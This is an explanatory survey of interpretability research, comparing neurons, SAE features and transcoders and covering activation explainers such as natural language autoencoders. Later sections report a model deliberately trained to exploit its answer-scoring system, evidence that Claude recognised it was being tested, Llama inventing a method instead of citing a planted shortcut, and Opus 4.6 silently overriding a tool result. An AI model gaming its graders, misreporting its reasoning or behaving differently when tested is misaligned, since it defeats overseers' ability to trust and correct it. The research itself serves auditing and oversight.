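Earlier circuit studies found neurons much less efficient than SAE features, but they treated the numbers in an MLP's output vector as neurons, rather than the activations inside the MLP. Each output number is a mixture of all the layer's neurons, because a step called the down projection adds up their contributions. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before this step, their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which encourages training to align concepts with single neurons.

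SAE features still did somewhat better, because the researchers were choosing neurons with a poor attribution method, Integrated Gradients. It averages a neuron's gradient over several steps, here ten, between its activation on one sentence and its activation on the counterpart with the other verb. RelP, the modified gradient that Neuron Lens also uses, needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap with SAE features closed. RelP's approximations affected only the choice of neurons, since the researchers tested the circuits on the unmodified model.

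A person could read descriptions of 200 neurons out of 458,752, but there are many more connections between neurons to examine. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Verb agreement is also a favourable case, because it comes up constantly and has only two possible answers.

The state-capital questions are harder because a model has to infer Texas from Dallas before it can answer Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution on this question and selected 23 whose Transluce descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. These formed six groups: "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier research at Anthropic had found the same categories in a different model, using transcoder features.

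The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed Llama's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made Llama name the capital of a different state.

This is good evidence that neurons can carry the intermediate steps of an answer, but weaker evidence about descriptions, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions and left out the other 234. Even so, a reader who found some of the chosen descriptions in the database would have trouble guessing the neurons' roles in this circuit. One neuron in the "Dallas" group is described as mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as being about words ending in "un".

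### How many neurons a whole model needs

A circuit for one choice can be small even if processing ordinary text uses most of the model. Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on ordinary text. At each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, making the correct next token about 6% less probable on average.

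Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Explainers usually work from a neuron's strongest activations. If the weak ones contribute little, a description that ignores them leaves out little of the neuron's effect.

The 7.8% figure comes from only one model, though, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Besides the experts it chooses for each token, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, which the researchers left untouched. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is counted. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

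inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
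| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the rise may come from the test itself, since larger models start with a lower loss and 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller allowance. The rise doesn't mean that neurons in larger models are harder to describe, but nobody can understand what a large model is doing at a token by reading 286,000 descriptions, however good each one is. An investigator has to ask about one choice at a time, as Arora and colleagues did, or find a way to group the neurons.

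inneratom-ai also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons process only the tokens that the model's router sends them, so their strongest activations may fall on just a few distinct tokens because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself.

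### What counts as one job

Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 descriptions before joining Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron polarities have one main function, often with small related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, Cammarata says OpenAI's project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

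Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends largely on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy" early in training, then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron's exemplars might call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining cases that look like arbitrary mixtures.

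Another neuron responds to the Titanic. It also activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines, so the number of topics it covers depends on how weak an activation one counts. Some of its apparently unrelated activations come just before the word "boat", a pattern that a tool missed because it used only the preceding text. As with Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, the activations are easier to explain when one knows the text that follows.

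These explanations are plausible, but people can easily find a link between two topics after the fact. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in single numbers from BERT's vectors. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on thresholds and advises against reading it too precisely. inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study to test it.

Tigges and colleagues tried to answer the question with less reliance on judgement. They traced which earlier neurons drove each important activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

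Liu and colleagues found several modes per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but they grouped written explanations of what activates a neuron, not the neuron's connections. Shone and Dunlap counted the concepts in a neuron's output and rarely found two unrelated ones at once. Whether a neuron has one function or several can therefore depend on the definition used. Liu and colleagues' definition is the most relevant to readers of input-side descriptions because it concerns how much of a neuron's activating text a single phrase can cover.

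Some researchers still consider neurons polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each activation contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. Their experiments, like those of Bricken and colleagues, used a one-layer model.

The disagreement may partly reflect differences between networks. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar difference between a dense language model and one that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons, then used each description to predict which of 20 new excerpts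 activated the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and about 61% of the time for a dense model with the same loss, a figure calculated from the reported 43% relative improvement. Guessing would score 50%.

The result shows that sparsity can make the average neuron much easier to describe, but it doesn't refute Bricken and colleagues' argument that training can favour polysemantic neurons even under such a restriction.

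### Testing descriptions written by agents

A description can be adequate only if the neuron has a clear role and the description states it correctly. Tigges and colleagues tested whether models could use the descriptions their agents had written. A judge model could use them to distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Models could also use them to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Activations simulated from the same descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablation.

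The writing test is the most striking, because the model had to create a strong trigger instead of recognising one. However, a description that was too narrow could still pass if it named the neuron's strongest trigger. A description that was too broad could still do well on the test behind the 95% figure, because random passages rarely include near misses. The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the simulator has to predict the activation at each token.

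All these results also depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests harder ones: patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, odd tokens that make models malfunction, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Researchers want interpretability tools mainly for unexpected behaviour, which is more likely on such text than on an encyclopedia article. A neuron with a tidy description on ordinary documents could do something different on these harder ones, just as number 221 in BERT's sentence vector seemed to change meaning with the dataset.

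testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation is more informative than simply reading the prompt. Many accurate descriptions would fail this check. If a prompt mentions Colorado, learning that a Colorado neuron is active adds little. The check is easier to pass with knowledge of a neuron's effects, as with the neurons in ADAG that fired on "ridiculous" and made harmful medical advice more likely.

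### What transcoders add

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. This suggests that neurons have some use as units of description, because otherwise a transcoder should learn features that look nothing like them.

To compare the two, they needed one input direction for each neuron polarity. A transcoder feature has a single vector that determines when it fires, but a gated neuron has two, w₁ and w₂. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(w₁·z) is almost the same as w₁·z, so

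activation ≈ (w₁·z)(w₂·z) = ¼ [((w₁ + w₂)·z)² − ((w₁ − w₂)·z)²]

Strong positive activations therefore occur when z points along w₁ + w₂, and strong negative ones when it points along w₁ − w₂. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random vectors with thousands of entries would have a similarity close to 0, so such a match is very unlikely to happen by chance.

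In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries. But they fired more than ten times as often as other features on average, and accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. In the Gemma 3 models, their share of late-layer activations grew from 57.9% in the smallest to 82.8% in the largest. Neuron features were rare in early layers and became common about halfway through the layers.

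Neuron features were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers trained a transcoder again from a different random starting point. These are the results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Features in the dictionary | Features that recurred | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A dictionary about 30 times as large had only a little more than twice as many recurring features. The final count, 22,000, is close to the number of neuron polarities in the layer, 20,480. Most of the extra features seem to depend on the random initialization. In these transcoders, the typical feature that didn't match a neuron kept much of its initial direction through training.

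The figure of over half doesn't hold for every kind of transcoder. In the ones in this table, neuron features accounted for 13–25% of activations, and all recurring features together for 14–30%. Most of the activity came from features that the second run did not reproduce. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a feature as a part of the model, but it also means transcoders can represent most of their activity without copying neurons.

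Shabalin and Piotrowski next asked whether the other features reflect anything the MLP does. They compared how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder change when the input changes slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, while the other features alone scored only about 0.05.

The researchers also replaced the MLPs with either a transcoder or the strongest neuron activations. The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, but the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to normal once the researchers had trained a linear correction for the neurons' combined output. Without that correction, the neurons performed badly. The comparison shows that some of what a transcoder learns improves its reconstruction without much effect on the model's predictions. Another test measured how much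 of an answer a graph of connected units accounts for, and only one of two sets of transcoders did better than neurons.

### Where neurons fall short

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons and transcoder features scored about the same on their top examples, but neurons did noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activations. This helps explain why Paulo and colleagues' neuron descriptions scored low.

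Features also did much better than neurons on specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases from web text, the researchers chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated each one most. It did for 75.6% of the features and close to 0% of the neurons.

The neurons still detected the phrases almost perfectly by the usual measure, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. A neuron can separate texts with a phrase from texts without it even if it responds more strongly to something else. In that case, an explainer would describe the neuron's strongest examples and never mention the phrase, so the second check is more informative for people who use descriptions. In the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons, 20.1% of the phrases passed the check.

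Dictionary features can also clarify what a few neurons do together. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, but none was specific to red. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't claim to know whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

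Single neurons were adequate units for describing how Llama-3.1-8B does addition. Other researchers had traced the computation to 28 neurons in layer 18, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching those neurons in three transcoders. Removing these features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of less closely matched features had no strong effect.

Overall, their results favour neurons for studying strong activations in the second half of a model, and learned features for studying early layers and narrow concepts. They measured interpretability only with automated methods, and all 13 transcoders came from dense base models, which have not been trained as chatbots.

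### Groups of neurons as units

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* argues that a good unit should accurately explain the model's activity and stay clear when the text changes. It finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both requirements, and proposes learning another kind of unit. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead kept neurons as the units and looked for groups of them that work together in Llama-3.1-8B.

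They ran the model on 10 million prompts and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution for the next token, using Monitor's attribution formula without the sign. They then linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities of up to 128 neurons. Unlike Monitor's linter, this method ignores the descriptions, so it can group neurons even if the text that activates them looks unrelated.

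The researchers then tested each community on new prompts. Ablating the community had to change the model's predictions substantially, and keeping it while ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave the predictions nearly unchanged. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence in OpenAI's ablation test and is also 0 when nothing changes. They also checked that ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers changed the predictions, since otherwise any group would pass the second test.

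One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the next word start with a vowel after "an". Ablating these six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The median was 0.053 when the researchers kept the six and ablated every other neuron in those layers, which have 86,016 in total, except four that they always left on because they are important on so many prompts. Other communities add numbers, close parentheses or copy a name from earlier in the prompt.

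Such communities explained only a minority of predictions. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community passed all the tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. When the researchers required a community to account for at least 12 layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. Many communities were also narrow. An AI classifier labeled 42.3% of the communities as related to common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5% as suppressing particular tokens. Only 3.7% involved retrieving information or computing something.

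The low coverage doesn't show that the other predictions depend on large numbers of neurons. The method covers only the last token of each prompt, so it misses computations that span several tokens. It also finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones. Each clustering run assigns a neuron to only one community, even though the neuron might take part in several computations.

For the behaviours it covers, the work gives a good reason to study neurons together. In the "an" community, the strongest neuron could produce most of the effect alone, yet removing any one of the six neurons barely changed the prediction because the others compensated. Someone who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered, and a correct description of any one neuron would not reveal the mistake. Not every community has such backups. In the one that copies names, ablating a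 single neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

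## Explainers that read activations directly, without example texts

Even with a good description of every neuron, a reader still has to work out what hundreds of active neurons represent together at one token. Some newer explainers instead take the residual stream vector (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B) and describe in words what it represents, without using individual neurons or example texts. Each description covers one token of one prompt, whereas a neuron's description summarises its behaviour across a large collection of text.

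### Teaching a model to describe its own vectors

A language model normally starts by looking up a stored vector for each token of its prompt. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced one of those vectors in an explainer model's input with a vector v from the model they wanted to explain. They used the rest of the prompt to ask what kinds of input activate v, and the explainer generated an answer in ordinary text.

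Untrained models do this poorly, so the Transluce and MIT researchers trained explainers on SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, the target answer was the description that let a simulator best predict the feature's activations. Transluce had used the same rule to choose neuron descriptions.

They tested the explainers on features left out of training and on full activations (whole residual stream vectors). For the features, a model judged how closely each answer matched the existing description. For full activations, they used a simulation score, which measures how well the answer predicts the dot product of v with the residual stream on other texts. Both scores are out of 100.

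| Explainer | New SAE features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after learning to align the two models' vectors | 74 | 34 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59 | 39 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 40 | 43 |

The nearest-neighbour method copies the description of the most similar training feature, so Llama's lead over it shows that the explainer learned to do more than match similar features. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama did about as well as nearest neighbours did with all of it, slightly worse by the judge's score and better by the simulation scores.

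Li and colleagues take the gap between Llama and Qwen as support for their "privileged access" hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The gap might instead mean that Llama is a better explainer in general, but Qwen did better when it was the subject. When the researchers asked both models what would happen to Qwen's answer if a hint were removed from the prompt, Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time and Llama 58%.

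"Privileged" may still be too strong a word, because having similar internal vectors seems to matter more than being the same model. The Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B and the older Llama-3-8B both explained Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 13 on full activations, but its score rose to 34 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' vectors.

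The method doesn't replace neuron descriptions. In early experiments, the explainers struggled with vectors from outside the residual stream, possibly because the researchers inserted them into the residual stream. A gated neuron also has no single direction that determines when it fires.

### Answering questions through a short list of concepts

An explainer that receives a whole activation can use any of its 4,096 numbers, and a reader can't tell which ones it used. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, forced the information through a list that people can inspect. Their system, also from Transluce, has two parts. An encoder turns the activation a at each token into a few active concepts:

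a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

W_enc scores 32,768 learned concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into a vector. The decoder, a finetuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives only a′ and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers split web passages into three parts of 16 tokens each. Llama processes the first two parts, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. This stage needs no labels. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

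The researchers then tested the system on behaviour that Llama doesn't report. In one test, they hid requests for dangerous instructions inside a story about a dream and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. The decoder mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama itself, scored below 30%. With a more convoluted disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the success rate.

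In another test, Llama had to name a very large prime, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the number, Llama tended to make up a clever method. The decoder was much more likely to mention the shortcut. However, it read activations from the message that contained the shortcut, so it could have recovered the shortcut from the prompt without detecting how Llama reached its answer.

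The list of concepts also lets a reader check surprising answers. When asked about Llama's refusals of harmful requests, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "legal or formal contexts". The researchers call this independent evidence, because a separate pipeline wrote the descriptions. But the description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts too.

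A similar check suggested another possible reason for Llama's trouble with decimals. When Llama compared numbers such as 9.9 and 9.11, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. If the numbers are read as dates, 9.11 comes after 9.9. But these concepts may not be specific to dates, just as the Bible neurons may not be specific to scripture.

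### Translating an activation into text and back

Both of these methods need some kind of answer key, whether feature descriptions or facts about a user. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the subject model. A verbalizer V turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor R tries to recover h from those paragraphs alone. Training minimises

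loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a good reconstruction.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. FVE rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to rely on a private code.

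Anthropic's researchers checked some explanations by intervening on the model. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the explanation suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They replaced the explanation's words about rabbits with words about mice, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the rhyme changed about half the time.

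In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and the researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test in which an AI auditor investigated a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The paper reports that auditors with an NLA found the underlying motive 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools.

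The evidence about what a model believes is harder to interpret. On 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, NLA explanations indicated that Claude knew it was taking a test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The results show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but the interpretation of that state as a belief comes from the verbalizer.

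### When the explainer invents

A description can help rebuild a vector and still be false. If a passage is about Korean royal records, naming the wrong king may bring the reconstructor closer to the right vector than naming no king. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of each one's claims. An explanation from an NLA they trained themselves gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names for a singer whose real name appeared in the passage as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

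The explanations were still informative enough for a second model, given nothing else, to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Some "unsupported" claims may also correctly describe what the model expects to come next, which the source text can't confirm. But invented names are plainly errors, and more training didn't remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In Lek and colleagues' own training runs, false or unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

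Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separately tested two abilities that a reconstruction score combines. Using one released NLA's reconstructor as the judge, he compared each explanation with explanations of other activations, and the correct one won all 320 comparisons. When he compared it with versions of itself that contained one false claim, the original won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from guessing. So an explanation can be excellent for identifying an activation but nearly useless for settling a particular fact about it.

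Explainers can also fill gaps from their own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods for putting activations into words. They taught a subject model facts about people with invented names and attributes, which the explainer didn't know, and both methods got every question wrong. When they reversed the arrangement, so that only the explainer knew the facts, it gave answers that the subject model could not have known. (Some of these were probably lucky, because each question had at most ten possible answers.)

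This complicates the case for self-explanation. A copy of the subject model is well placed to interpret its vectors, but it shares the model's knowledge and tendencies, so a description it makes up may sound exactly like something the model would represent.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final stage of training, which made the claims substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead reconstructed the source text from the activation and had a separate model answer questions about that text, which a reader can inspect.

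### What a reader gains and gives up

A direct explainer can use everything in the vector at one token. The full vector would probably show, for instance, whether Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron was firing on a text about passwords or the Bible. The explainer may also recover information that the model can't state. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of a person writing an essay in English, the period of a book and the age group of a blogger. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen did better with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the original text.

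An explanation can describe what a model represents without showing why the model acted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI agent a conversation and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with access to an NLA, an SAE or a model trained to answer questions about activations than it did with the conversation alone. The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

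An NLA also gives the reader no fixed list of descriptions. It samples new text each time, so correcting one explanation does not correct the next. In Transluce's database, by contrast, anyone can look up a neuron, compare its description with its exemplars and report an error, and the next person will find the same entry. A reader can't trace a sentence in an NLA's explanation to the part of the activation that produced it, whereas a Monitor user can trace a cluster name to its neurons and their exemplars. The concept decoder keeps some of this traceability because each of its 32,768 concepts has its own description, but its decoder can still produce a wrong conclusion from the right concepts.

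Transluce paid about $21,000 once to describe every neuron, and looking up a description costs almost nothing. An NLA instead writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token conversation at one layer takes about 5 million tokens. Averaging activations over several tokens reduces this total, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it diluted the signal from a secret word that appeared mainly at one position. Moderate averaging did make it easier to detect that a model had invented a fact, because the evidence was spread over many tokens.

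The two approaches can be used together. In one of Anthropic's tests, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced how sparse dictionary features influenced the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for 92 on the tool's output.
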